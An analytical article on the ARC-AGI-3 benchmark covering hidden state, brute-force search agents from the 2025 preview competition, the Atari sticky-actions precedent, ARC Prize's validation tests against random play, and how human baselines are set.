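Aliasing also makes search fail in ARC-AGI-3 itself. Skoutnev and colleagues ran the same search algorithm twice on each level, once in the real game and once in a program their agent had written to simulate it. The algorithm, breadth-first search, tries all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences, and so on, skipping any frame it has already seen. Search usually did better in the real game, as one would expect, because the real game always applies the correct rules. Starting from the beginning of each level, it solved 61 of the 174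 levels they could compare. But it found no solution on level 1 of re86 or level 2 of su15, because it treated positions with identical frames as the same. The search in the agent's program found solutions of 20 and 12 moves for these levels, and both worked in the real game. On three levels of tn36, treating identical frames as the same position made the search in the real game fail even when it started only six moves from the end.

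Those five levels are a small part of the public set, but more may be affected. On 111 levels, mostly long ones, neither search found a working solution from the start, so aliasing could have gone unnoticed there. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own search agent, which identifies positions by their frames. They expect it to fail if the environment is only partially observable.

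Hidden state makes brute-force search look good when the hidden fact is a single choice from a short list and wrong choices reveal nothing. But it obstructs the search when a hidden fact changes what later moves do, because the program then has to find the right combination and may not detect that it has made progress.

### Why did ARC Prize ask for hidden state?

In its call for game ideas on the *ARC-AGI-3* web page, ARC Prize listed hidden state before theory of mind (working out what others know or want), long-term planning and dealing with other agents.

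ARC Prize didn't explain the choice, but the same page lists memory among the abilities an interactive benchmark should test. If every frame showed the complete state, a player that knew the rules could choose the best move without remembering earlier frames. Hidden state makes memory necessary, and it also makes exploration harder because the player has to find out about the current situation as well as the rules.

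ARC Prize may also have used aliasing to make the games harder to solve by brute force, though there is no direct evidence of this. In its report on the 2025 preview, it concluded that some of the games were "too friendly to random search", and two of the three highest-placed entries had worked by mapping frames. Aliasing would have made both random search and frame mapping harder.

The web page also set limits that rule out many unfair games. A person should be able to learn a game in less than a minute and finish it in five to ten minutes. A hunt for one unmarked cell among 4,096 would fail both limits. But the blind version of the button game would meet them, because anyone can understand it in seconds and nobody needs more than 64 presses. It would also meet the requirement that at least two testers complete the game, since every patient tester would finish it.

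The technical paper says that difficulty should come from combining what the player has learned and not from obscurity, which is the rule that comes closest to excluding hidden state. But designers have to apply the rule themselves, and a designer who knows where the right button is may not notice that the player has no way to tell. ARC Prize has since acknowledged a "luck factor" in at least one level, while maintaining that imperfect information "isn't inherently a problem".

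### The Atari precedent

The Arcade Learning Environment, an earlier benchmark, had a similar problem. It lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The console had no source of randomness, so each game always started in the same state and the same inputs always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that a program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of inputs, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

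A program called the Brute, written before that study, does exactly this. It stores the histories it has played in a tree and records how well each branch turned out. Because the games are deterministic, one trial of a branch is enough to know its value. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random action in case it leads to something better. In a comparison that also predated the study, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

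The proposed remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. A memorised sequence of 20 moves, each different from the one before, has only a 0.3% chance of running as planned. A player that watches the screen can see what went wrong and correct it.

The study compared the Brute with two learning programs. One of them was DQN, a neural network that learns from the images on the screen. These are average scores after 50 million frames of play:

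| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute was the best of the three programs at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions it was the worst at all five games, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, made sticky actions its default. Sticky actions usually lowered scores in Dopamine too, but Rainbow, a more advanced learning program, still did better than DQN. The Farama Foundation still warns about memorised sequences in its documentation and recommends sticky actions as one way to prevent them.

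The Atari games and the blind buttons fail as tests because a program can do well on them without using what is on the screen. This suggests a simple check for any level, which is to compare the score of an agent that sees the screen with that of an agent that receives no frames and is told only when it has won. The agent without frames would do far worse in the marked and lamp versions, but just as well in the blind version.

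Sticky actions would not solve the problem in ARC-AGI-3 as they did in Atari. The Brute needed a huge amount of practice, which did not lower its Atari scores. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the start of a game, so finding a sequence by trial and error already counts against the player. Sticky actions also would not separate the players in the blind version, since a repeated press would add the same amount to the reasoner's action count as to the enumerator's. And they would make it impossible to replay a recorded game exactly, which is one of the checks ARC Prize runs on its environments.

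Sticky actions worked because they ruined the Brute's scores and left those of the learning programs almost unchanged. A designer can get a similar separation for hidden state by adding something like the lamp, which helps the reasoner but not the enumerator.

### Isn't guessing the intelligent thing to do?

One could object that it is fine to reward trial and error in the blind version, because it is the right strategy there. A player who realises that there is no clue and works through the buttons has judged the situation correctly, unlike one who keeps inventing theories about them. On this view, the enumerator scores highly because it does what an intelligent player would do.

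Guessing suits this level because no strategy needs fewer presses on average, so it would be unfair to mark a player down for it. But the enumerator would behave the same way if the right button were flashing. A high score in the blind version therefore doesn't distinguish a player that chose to guess after considering the alternatives from one that can't do anything else. This is a fault in the test rather than the player, since the benchmark is meant to make that distinction.

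In the blind version, a player scores higher if it remembers which buttons it has tried. It can expect 83%, compared with about 62% if it presses buttons at random and forgets. But a program of a few lines can keep track of 64 buttons.

The difference between the players shows when they are tested on other levels too. Over an equal mixture of the three versions, the reasoner averages 94% and the enumerator 36%. The more marked levels were replaced with blind ones, the narrower the gap would be and the more the result would depend on luck. If only some were replaced, the reasoner would still come out ahead in a long enough test, unless it wasted many actions looking for clues.

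Recent results put a rough limit on how many levels are blind. In a blind level, an agent has only an even chance of needing fewer presses than the human median. If a tenth of all levels were blind, even a perfect agent could expect to beat the median on only 95% of levels. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96%, which suggests that no more than about 8% of the levels it played were blind. The limit is somewhat higher if the human testers guessed carelessly, for instance by pressing the same button twice. Results from the public games are consistent with this. In the best run by Lehmann and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels with 61% fewer actions than the human baselines combined, which would be almost impossible if most of those actions were guesses.

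This limit applies only to levels that consist entirely of guessing. A level may instead require understanding for most of its length and then make the player choose between two identical doors. An agent that has learned the rules well can beat the human median on such a level even after choosing the wrong door, so its results don't show that the choice was a guess.

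## How far did agents get by searching without understanding?

In the summer of 2025, a program that looked only for actions that change the screen completed 18 of the 25 levels in ARC Prize's three private preview games. It used 255,964 actions, or about 85,000 per game. People need far fewer. The scale on ARC Prize's plot of human runs through the public preview games ends at 600 actions per game, although some people exceeded that.

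The program, StochasticGoose, won a contest that ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Developers built their agents using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and ARC Prize then ran the agents on three private games the developers had not seen (sp80, lp85 and as66). ARC Prize ranked the agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Rudakov and colleagues, who also entered an agent, report that agents were limited to eight hours for the three private games at ten actions per second, which allows 96,000 actions per game.

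ARC Prize received 12 submissions, tested eight of them on the private games and listed seven as top submissions:

| Agent | Method | Levels completed, of 25 | Games completed, of 3 | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 2 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search with a map of frames and a learned ranking | 13 | 1 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
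| Explore It Till You Solve It (Rudakov and colleagues) | Search with a map of frames | 12 | 0 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with fixed rules | 11 | 1 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 0 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 0 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 0 | 79 | 3.70% |

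ARC Prize classed the four agents that completed the most levels as "smart random". All four searched, but they chose what to try next in different ways.

### StochasticGoose: repeat what changes the frame

Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a small research lab in Zurich, built StochasticGoose in two weeks. Its core is a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects local patterns in images. According to *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, Tufa Labs' documentation for the code, the network estimates how likely each frame is to change after each of the five non-click actions and after a click on each of the 4,096 cells. The agent then picks a type of action at random, favouring those with high estimates. If it picks a click, it chooses the cell in the same way.

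After each action, the agent checks whether the frame changed and adds the result to its training examples. It stores up to 200,000 different combinations of frame and action. When it reaches a new level, it deletes the examples and resets the network.

On vc33, the agent first made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect, then learned which parts of the screen respond and clicked mostly on those. This helps a lot in games with clicks. Suppose that 20 of the 4,096 cells respond and that a level requires clicks on two particular cells in the right order. Learning to click only on those 20 cells improves a program's chance of getting both right in two clicks from one in 16.8 million to one in 400.

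However, the network learns nothing about the goal. Moves toward winning and moves away from it both change the frame, so they are equally good training examples. The method also helps much less in a game with four arrow keys, where most moves change something. If an important action has no visible effect, the network will learn to avoid it.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with the Tufa Labs team, Smit describes a plan for a more ambitious agent that would try to predict the next frame and explore wherever its predictions failed. Smit didn't have time to get this working, so Smit assumed instead that any change in the frame was interesting. Smit calls the result brute force and says it was "not at all" the kind of solution Chollet was looking for.

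StochasticGoose's simplicity may have helped it win. It was far from the top of the leaderboard before the final test, which Smit attributes to how very easy it was to build an agent that fitted the known games too closely. A program that assumes only that useful actions change the frame relies on little that is specific to those games.

### Blind Squirrel: learn what progress looks like

Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, builds a map of the frames it has seen and the actions that connect them. It drops actions that change nothing or lead it in a circle. This much is plain search, but the agent also learns from the levels it completes. After each one, it works backwards and labels the frames on its map with their distance from the end. It then trains a small image-recognition network on these labels to rank the actions available in new frames.

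Unlike StochasticGoose, it therefore has some information about which way the goal lies, but only after it has completed a level by search. It also learns only to judge how promising a frame looks. If the next level adds a new mechanic, frames that used to be close to the exit may no longer be.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes both programs as informed search that covers as much of the action space as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. That description fits StochasticGoose well but slightly understates Blind Squirrel, which uses its past wins to guide its search.

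### How the graph explorer works

Rudakov and colleagues' agent doesn't learn at all. It has no neural network and needs no training. It explores each level systematically, in four steps:

1. **Segment the frame.** The program divides the picture into connected areas of a single colour and treats each area as one possible target for a click. This reduces 4,096 cells to a much shorter list. It also looks for status bars and masks them.
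2. **Rank the actions.** In games with clicks, it sorts the areas into five tiers according to size, shape and colour, with the likeliest buttons at the top and probable status bars at the bottom.
3. **Record the result.** It computes a short code from the masked picture, which identifies the position. For each position it stores which actions it has tried and where each one led.
4. **Go to the nearest untested action.** If the current position has an untested action in the top tier, the program picks one at random. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a position that has one. Only when none remain anywhere within reach does it add the next tier.

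Suppose a level opens on frame A, with two buttons in the top tier. The agent presses the left button and gets frame B, which has the same two buttons. It presses left again and returns to A. Next it presses the right button, and nothing happens. It has now tried both buttons in A, so it looks for the nearest untested one, the right button in B. It presses left to get to B and then presses right.

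The program masks status bars because in these games the bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. Without the mask, the same arrangement of objects would look like a new position every time the bar shrank, and the map would never link back to positions already visited. But the mask also makes the program treat positions that differ only in the remaining steps as the same, although a route that works with 30 steps left will fail with five.

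Restarts caused trouble in the official test for a different reason. If an action made the level restart, the program failed to mark it as tested. Whenever that action was also the nearest untested one, the agent kept returning to it and restarting the level. The agent completed 12 private levels in the competition, enough for third place, but a median of 16 in five later runs. Rudakov and colleagues blame this error for the difference.

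In the later runs the agent also completed a median of 14 public levels, which gives the paper's headline result of 30 out of 52. (The per-level results include only 13 public levels that any run completed, so the correct total may be 29.)

Rudakov and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. A random agent completed six private levels and three public ones. Restricting clicks to the coloured areas helped a lot on the public games, where the agent completed five levels of vc33 and two of ft09. It helped only slightly on the private games. Adding a preference for untested actions, without the ability to travel to them, made the agent slightly worse on as66. The full method completed 19 levels, ten of them private. So on the private games, the agent gained most from being able to return to untested actions elsewhere on the map.

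### Why larger levels defeated it

With the full eight hours, the agent had up to 24 times as many actions per game, but the number of levels rose only from 19 to 30. The median number of actions per level shows why:

| Level | vc33 | ls20 | ft09 | as66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 124 | 125 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 3,200 | 177 | 44 |
| 3 | 36 | never | 20,000 | 123 |
| 4 | 321 | never | never | 99 |
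| 5 | 287 | never | never | 2,200 |
| 6 | 69,000 | never | never | 1,300 |
| 7 | 4,700 | never | never | 363 |
| 8 | 917 | never | never | 1,300 |
| 9 | never | – | never | 3,400 |

(The tenth level of ft09 also defeated it.)

In vc33, the agent took about 75 times as many actions on level 6 as on level 8, even though level 8 comes later. For a search program, a level is hard if it has many reachable positions, whether or not the idea behind it is difficult. Rudakov and colleagues say the work grows in proportion to the number of positions, and that this explains the failures on ls20 and the later levels of ft09.

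Each mechanic added to a game can multiply the number of positions. An invented level like those in ls20, with 100 squares to stand on and a key that can have four shapes, has 400 positions. If the key can also have four colours, there are 1,600. Three pellets, each either still there or eaten, bring the total to 12,800. With four moves to test in each position, the program has 51,200 moves to try. A person needs to learn only once that a particular object changes the key's colour, but the program has to rediscover it for every combination of square, shape and pellets.

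The preview hardly tested hidden state, the other weakness that Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge. ls20 restricts the view only in its eighth level, and the agent never got past the second. Its failure on that game is evidence about how it handles large maps, but doesn't show how it would have coped with a hidden one.

### Fewer levels, higher score

If ARC Prize had ranked the agents by score, Fluxonian would have come second instead of fifth. It completed only five levels, but its score of 8.04% was higher than those of the three agents that completed between 11 and 13. Fluxonian used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to look at the frames and write Python code to play the game. Waiting for the model limited it to about 4,000 actions per game.

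The low total did not raise its score directly, since only the actions on the five completed levels mattered.

We can estimate how efficient the agents were on the levels they completed. The preview took place before the benchmark began squaring efficiencies and weighting levels, so the score was probably a plain average of efficiencies. Tomas Engine's result supports this. It scored 3.70%, which is 1/27, the value of one level out of nine in one game out of three. It must have matched the human action count on the first level of as66, the only private game with nine levels, and completed nothing else.

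On this assumption, Fluxonian's average efficiency on its completed levels was about 40%, compared with 17–18% for StochasticGoose, 12–13% for Blind Squirrel and 7–8% for Rudakov and colleagues' agent. The present formula would widen these gaps because it squares efficiency. An efficiency of 40% earns 16% of a level's credit and an efficiency of 8% earns 0.6%, so a fivefold advantage becomes 25-fold.

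This doesn't show that Fluxonian understood the games. It could average 40% by completing two levels at human speed and three after very long searches, and some early levels were easy to complete quickly by any method. For example, the graph explorer typically needed about 40 actions for each of the first two levels of as66. When Rudakov and colleagues gave a random agent the same 4,000 actions per game, it completed six private levels, one more than Fluxonian, though a difference of one level in a single run means little.

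The old score could be generous to an agent that did very little. Tomas Engine earned slightly more for one level than the graph explorer did for 12. The level weights have since corrected much of this. In a game with nine levels, the first level now counts for 1/45 of the game's score, so the same performance would earn Tomas Engine 0.74% in total.

### What happened to the winning method

ARC Prize admitted that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search. It did not name them, but as66 is an obvious candidate. The graph explorer completed all nine levels of as66 in each of the five later runs, and seven of them within 4,000 actions.

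The games in the full benchmark are much harder, and Smit says that ARC Prize also changed them to defeat StochasticGoose. In the preview, an action with no effect left the whole frame unchanged, including the bar that shows the remaining steps. In the new games, the bar moves after every valid action, so the frame always changes and a network that predicts changes has nothing to learn. A programmer could get round this by masking the bar, as Rudakov and colleagues did, so the change blocks only the simplest version of the method.

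A good efficiency score is harder to achieve by searching without understanding. A person needs fewer than five actions to complete level 1 in the released version of vc33. An agent that starts with 350 useless clicks would get at best about 0.02% of the credit for that level. Level 6 takes a person about 50 actions, whereas the graph explorer needed 69,000 to complete level 6 in the preview version. If the two versions of level 6 are comparable, the graph explorer would get about one two-millionth of the credit.

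The winning approach "collapsed" once ARC Prize added efficiency scoring and unseen games, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's description of the interview, and Tufa Labs gave it up. The team's next agent, The Duck, is a small language model that writes and runs Python code. ARC Prize (2026) awarded it first place at the first milestone of the 2026 competition, but Banwait reports that it scored only 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games. The new games were still hard after a small language model replaced blind search.

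ARC Prize notes in its analysis of GPT-6 Astra that brute-force methods still need far more actions than people do, while frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

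## How are environments tested against brute force before release?

Before ARC Prize releases a game, a program plays it at random for up to a million moves, and the game fails if random play beats any level after the tutorial. ARC Prize also maps the positions a player can reach in a level to estimate how often random play would win, and accepts at most one win in 10,000 attempts.

Brute force had worked on the foundation's tests before. In 2020, the best entry in the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second benchmark, reports that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search, which tries huge numbers of small programs until one fits the examples. Search programs also did best in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize then promised to make later games more resistant to brute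 force.

### Random play, fuzzing and replays

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview with two of the makers, ARC Prize's president Gregory Kamradt says that each game began as a half-page description, which the whole team could criticise. A developer then built the game for colleagues to play, and finally people who had never seen it tried to beat it. Automatic tests ran alongside these stages. After checking that a game loads and runs, the developers put it through four rounds, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes:

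1. A program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps, and no level may fall by accident. This catches trivial or broken games, for instance one that awards a win for any click.
2. A longer run lasts 1,000,000 steps, during which random play may not beat any level after the tutorial.
3. Another 1,000,000 steps, spread across all levels, serve as a fuzzing test. Fuzzing means feeding software masses of random input to provoke errors. The developers look for crashes, invalid frames, faults that only rare sequences of actions trigger, and inconsistent hidden-state behaviour.
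4. The engine replays recordings of known wins and losses, and has to reproduce them exactly.

The long runs take little time because the engine has to produce at least 1,000 frames a second. If each step produces one frame, a million steps take at most 17 minutes.

A reset that restores the picture but leaves a hidden switch on would be one example of an inconsistency in hidden state. The same moves from the same frame would then work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a player who had worked out the intended rules couldn't explain why. Random play is good at finding such faults because it includes actions few people would try, such as undoing ten moves in a row. But the fuzzing test checks only for errors, so it wouldn't catch a game that runs correctly but hides a fact players can only guess.

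Replays are also useful after release. ARC Prize's changelog lists new versions of 15 games, and replaying an old solution is a quick way to check whether it still works in a new version.

### Mapping a level

The second part of the validation tries to map the whole level instead of sampling it through random play. A program builds a graph in which each node is a game state and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another. It starts from the state after a reset, lists the valid actions and tries them one by one. After each action, it computes a short code, or hash, from the new frame and the hidden state. If the hash is new, the program adds a node. Otherwise it draws the edge to the existing node, so different routes to the same state lead to the same node. It marks the nodes where the player wins and records an invalid action as an edge back to the same node. The program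 stops when it has no actions left to try or reaches a limit on time, steps, nodes or edges.

The designers can include the hidden state in their map because they have access to the game's internal variables. In the lever-and-door game described earlier, an agent that maps frames records only one node, because pulling the lever doesn't change the frame. The designers' map has two nodes, one for the locked door and one for the unlocked door. Pushing the door changes nothing if it is locked and wins the game if it is unlocked. The designers' map therefore avoids state aliasing, although players still face it.

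Including the hidden state makes the graph larger. In the first level of ls20, the player has three lives, and the same pattern of states appears three times in the graph. A step counter multiplies the states much faster, because standing on a square with 20 steps left is a different state from standing there with 19. Rudakov and colleagues' agent masks the step bar to avoid this growth, but if the designers' program ignored the counter, it could misjudge which routes reach the exit in time.

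The designers could also use the map to measure a level's aliasing by counting the frames that belong to more than one node. *ARC-AGI-3* does not report this count.

### From the map to a chance of winning

If the map is complete, the designers can calculate exactly how often random play wins. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't set out the calculation, but the standard method is short. Let P(*s*) be the chance of winning from state *s*. It is 1 if the player has won and 0 if the attempt is over. For a player who picks each of *m* actions equally often,

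P(*s*) = (1/*m*) · [P(*s*₁) + P(*s*₂) + … + P(*s*ₘ)]

where *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the states to which the actions lead.

Suppose the lever-and-door game ends after three moves. With one move left, a random player wins half the time if the door is unlocked and never if it is locked. The chances for longer attempts follow from these:

| Moves left | Chance if unlocked | Chance if locked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
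| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

Each attempt starts with a locked door and a limit of three moves, so random play wins half of all attempts. Without the limit, random play would be certain to win eventually, as it would in any level where the player can't lose or get permanently stuck. A threshold for random wins therefore makes sense only if attempts end at some point, as they do in many ARC-AGI-3 games when the player runs out of steps.

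Large levels are impossible to map completely, but a partial map can still put bounds on the chance that random play wins. Suppose random play reaches a known win in one of 50,000 attempts and leaves the mapped part in one of 20,000. The chance of winning is then at least 1 in 50,000, if every attempt that leaves the mapped part loses, and at most 7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 14,000, if they all win. The level meets the threshold either way. But if a fifth of all attempts left the mapped part, the upper bound would be above 20%, and the map couldn't show whether the level meets the threshold.

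Random play has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, which is 28 times the chance the threshold allows. If the three lives are independent and start from the same position, the chance per life is about 1 in 1,064. The level is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random agents will sometimes get through tutorials. This is hard to reconcile with the first round of testing, in which random play must not beat any level within 50,000 steps. If an attempt at ls20 lasts 100 moves, that round contains 500 attempts, and random play would beat the first level in about three out of four such rounds. ARC Prize presumably makes an exception for tutorials in that round too.

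The result also depends on how random actions are chosen. The sample agent in ARC Prize's documentation first picks a type of action, with each type equally likely, and picks a cell only if the type is a click. A program could instead treat every possible click as a separate action. Suppose a game offers four arrow keys and the click, and a player wins a level by pressing "up" three times at the start. If the sample agent chose among only those five types, its chance of doing this would be 1 in 125. If all 4,100 possible actions were equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 69 billion, because nearly all of them are clicks, and a trivial level would easily pass the validation. *ARC-AGI-3* does not specify which method the validation uses.

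### What a chance of one in 10,000 rules out

At the threshold, a random player almost never wins in a few attempts, but probably wins if it can keep trying:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Dividing a game into levels doesn't protect it from repeated random attempts, because a player who loses restarts only the current level. If a game has a first level like that of ls20 and five more levels exactly at the threshold, a random player needs about 50,000 attempts on average to finish it. At 100 moves per attempt, that is five million moves, which the engine can process in under an hour and a half.

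The threshold therefore has to be combined with an action limit or an efficiency score, and ARC-AGI-3 has both. The cutoff at five times the human action count allows about five attempts if each is as long as a typical human solution, so random play completes the level 0.05% of the time. Without the cutoff, a win after 10,000 such attempts would earn one hundred-millionth of the level's credit.

At 100 moves per attempt, the million-step run contains 10,000 attempts. A level exactly at the threshold, which random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average, has a 37% chance of passing the run without a win. A level that random play wins once in 3,300 attempts would pass about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that a level meets the actual threshold, the designers would need about 30,000 attempts without a win, or three million moves. When the map is too incomplete to give a useful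 bound, the million-step run is therefore a somewhat weaker guarantee than the 1-in-10,000 threshold suggests.

### Design rules against search

The tests can screen out games that are easy to brute-force, but the designers also follow rules meant to prevent such games from being built. Every game must contain several mechanics, and later levels must combine what the player learned earlier. The designers consider merely scaling up one mechanic a mistake.

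The teaching example in ARC Prize's documentation breaks these rules. The player clicks on coloured shapes to remove them. The first level has one shape on a board of 8 by 8 squares, and the fifth has 64 shapes on a board of 64 by 64. There is no penalty for wrong clicks and the player can't lose, so random clicking will eventually complete the game. The last four levels test only patience, because a person who has understood the first has nothing left to learn.

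Combining mechanics makes search harder because each new mechanic can multiply the number of positions, as in the example of the key with four shapes and four colours. The first level, by contrast, is easy because it has to show the player how the game responds without any instructions. A level that simple can often be beaten by accident, so the first level has the smallest weight in the score.

Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. Kamradt told Push to Talk that language models often mistake a game for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and can't correct the error. To check whether two of its own games differ enough, ARC Prize compares the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

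This test is lenient and mainly catches near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest program for each of two games is 200 lines long, for a total of 400. The pair fails only if a joint program has 200 lines or fewer, which would mean that the second game adds nothing to the first. If the games share 80% of their logic, the joint program needs about 240 lines and the pair passes. If one program has 100 lines and the other 300, the joint program can't be shorter than 300, so the pair passes even if the longer game contains the whole of the shorter one. In practice, the test might catch somewhat more, because programmers rarely find the shortest program and a joint solution might reveal a simplification that they had missed.

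### Why the private games are unlike the public ones

A developer can also avoid exploration by preparing for the test in advance. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard.

Keeping some games secret prevents such replays, but secrecy is not enough if the secret games resemble the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it seems not to have been enough for the static puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours that its numbers stand for, yet the model used the right colours in its reasoning. ARC Prize infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them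 and train on the solutions, until few of the private puzzles differ much from those it has trained on.

ARC Prize therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. It also made most of the games private or semi-private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably won't help with the others because they are "too unique and dissimilar".

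Some evidence suggests that the separation works. According to ARC Prize, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third at the first milestone of the 2026 competition, found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

ARC Prize's own experiment is less convincing. The organization hired researchers to build harnesses, the software that passes frames to a model and submits its moves, using only the public games ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so this harness did help with one of two new games.

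### Stronger opponents than random play

A level that random play rarely solves may still be easy for a program that searches more cleverly. In the earlier example of two clicks in the right order, random play has a chance of 1 in 16.8 million, far below the threshold. Once an agent like StochasticGoose has learned which cells respond, its chance is 1 in 400, which is 25 times above the threshold.

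A program that keeps a map does even better. If a level has 100 positions and four possible moves, and only one sequence of 12 moves wins, 12 random moves again have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of winning. A program that can recognise positions has only 400 moves to test, plus the moves needed to travel between positions. In the preview, the graph explorer that Rudakov and colleagues built solved about ten levels that random play did not, although both agents had the same number of actions and neither understood the games.

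A brute-force agent tests an environment better if it follows even a few fixed rules. According to ARC Prize, the second-placed entry at the 2026 milestone, by a competitor called Reki, relies mainly on a language model, but when it explores, it favours clicking small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. If clicking one kind of object never changes anything, the agent stops clicking that kind for the rest of the level.

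ARC Prize could run search programs like these on every candidate game and reject any game where they come close to human action counts. Dries Smit says it changed the games to defeat StochasticGoose, and if he is right, it did have search agents in mind. But the acceptance threshold in *ARC-AGI-3* refers only to random play, and the scores of successful agents can't replace a trial with search programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses about the rules in short batches of actions and records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. It has no learned exploration policy, and its best submission scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Testing hypotheses evidently works on these games, but that score doesn't show how well a good search program would do.

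### Guesses that pass every test

The threshold excludes the simplest kind of guessing game. In the blind version of the 64-button level, random play has a 1 in 64 chance of winning on the first press, so the level would fail the random test unless it were a tutorial. A level where players had to find two unmarked cells without any feedback would pass that test easily, but human testers would be very unlikely to finish it.

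Both checks can miss a guess inside a longer level. Suppose a player has to work out a route of 12 moves and then choose between eight identical doors, only one of which leads out. A random player has a 1 in 134 million chance of succeeding. Human testers learn the route, try a door, and start again if it is the wrong one, so most finish within a few minutes. The level is consistent, its solution replays correctly, and most of it requires understanding, but players have no way to infer which door is right.

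The designers' map also doesn't show that the player has to guess, because it covers only the level as built, with the exit behind, say, the fifth door. To detect the guess, the designers would have to copy the level, move the exit behind another door, and check whether a player could tell the two versions apart before choosing.

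## How is the human baseline set, and how much of it is luck?

ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. These people were paid members of the public who had never seen the game. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize changed the rule after it found a level on which an unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score.

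### The human study

During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize collected human results online and counted only each player's first run. Some people may have played anonymously before logging in, so ARC Prize couldn't be sure that these were first runs, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*. For the full benchmark, it therefore tested people in person at a centre in San Francisco.

Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. The organisers did not mention ARC Prize or AI. They told participants which actions were available, but not the rules or the goal. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level, but couldn't go back to an earlier one. After 20 minutes the organisers asked the player to wrap up, and after 30 they ended the attempt.

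*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's announcement of the human dataset gives 458 participants. Excluded sessions may account for the difference. The researchers left out people who rushed through the games with little effort and skipped the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus. The paper also says that exactly ten people tried each game, but in the published data 24 of the 25 public games have between 10 and 15 plays, and lp85 has 54.

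The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so most people who failed stopped long before the time limit. They had a reason to stop, since the next game might be an easier way to earn $5. Some might have finished if they had kept trying.

### Can a typical person finish these games?

ARC Prize claims that humans can solve 100% of the environments because it accepted a game only if at least two people independently completed all its levels. The claim doesn't mean that a typical person solves most of the games. Players completed the whole game in 145 (42%) of the 342 recorded plays of the public games. At that rate, someone who tried nine games, about the average for a session, would finish roughly four. Only ten of the 25 public games had a completion rate of at least 50%. The private games are harder by design, so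 their completion rate may be lower.

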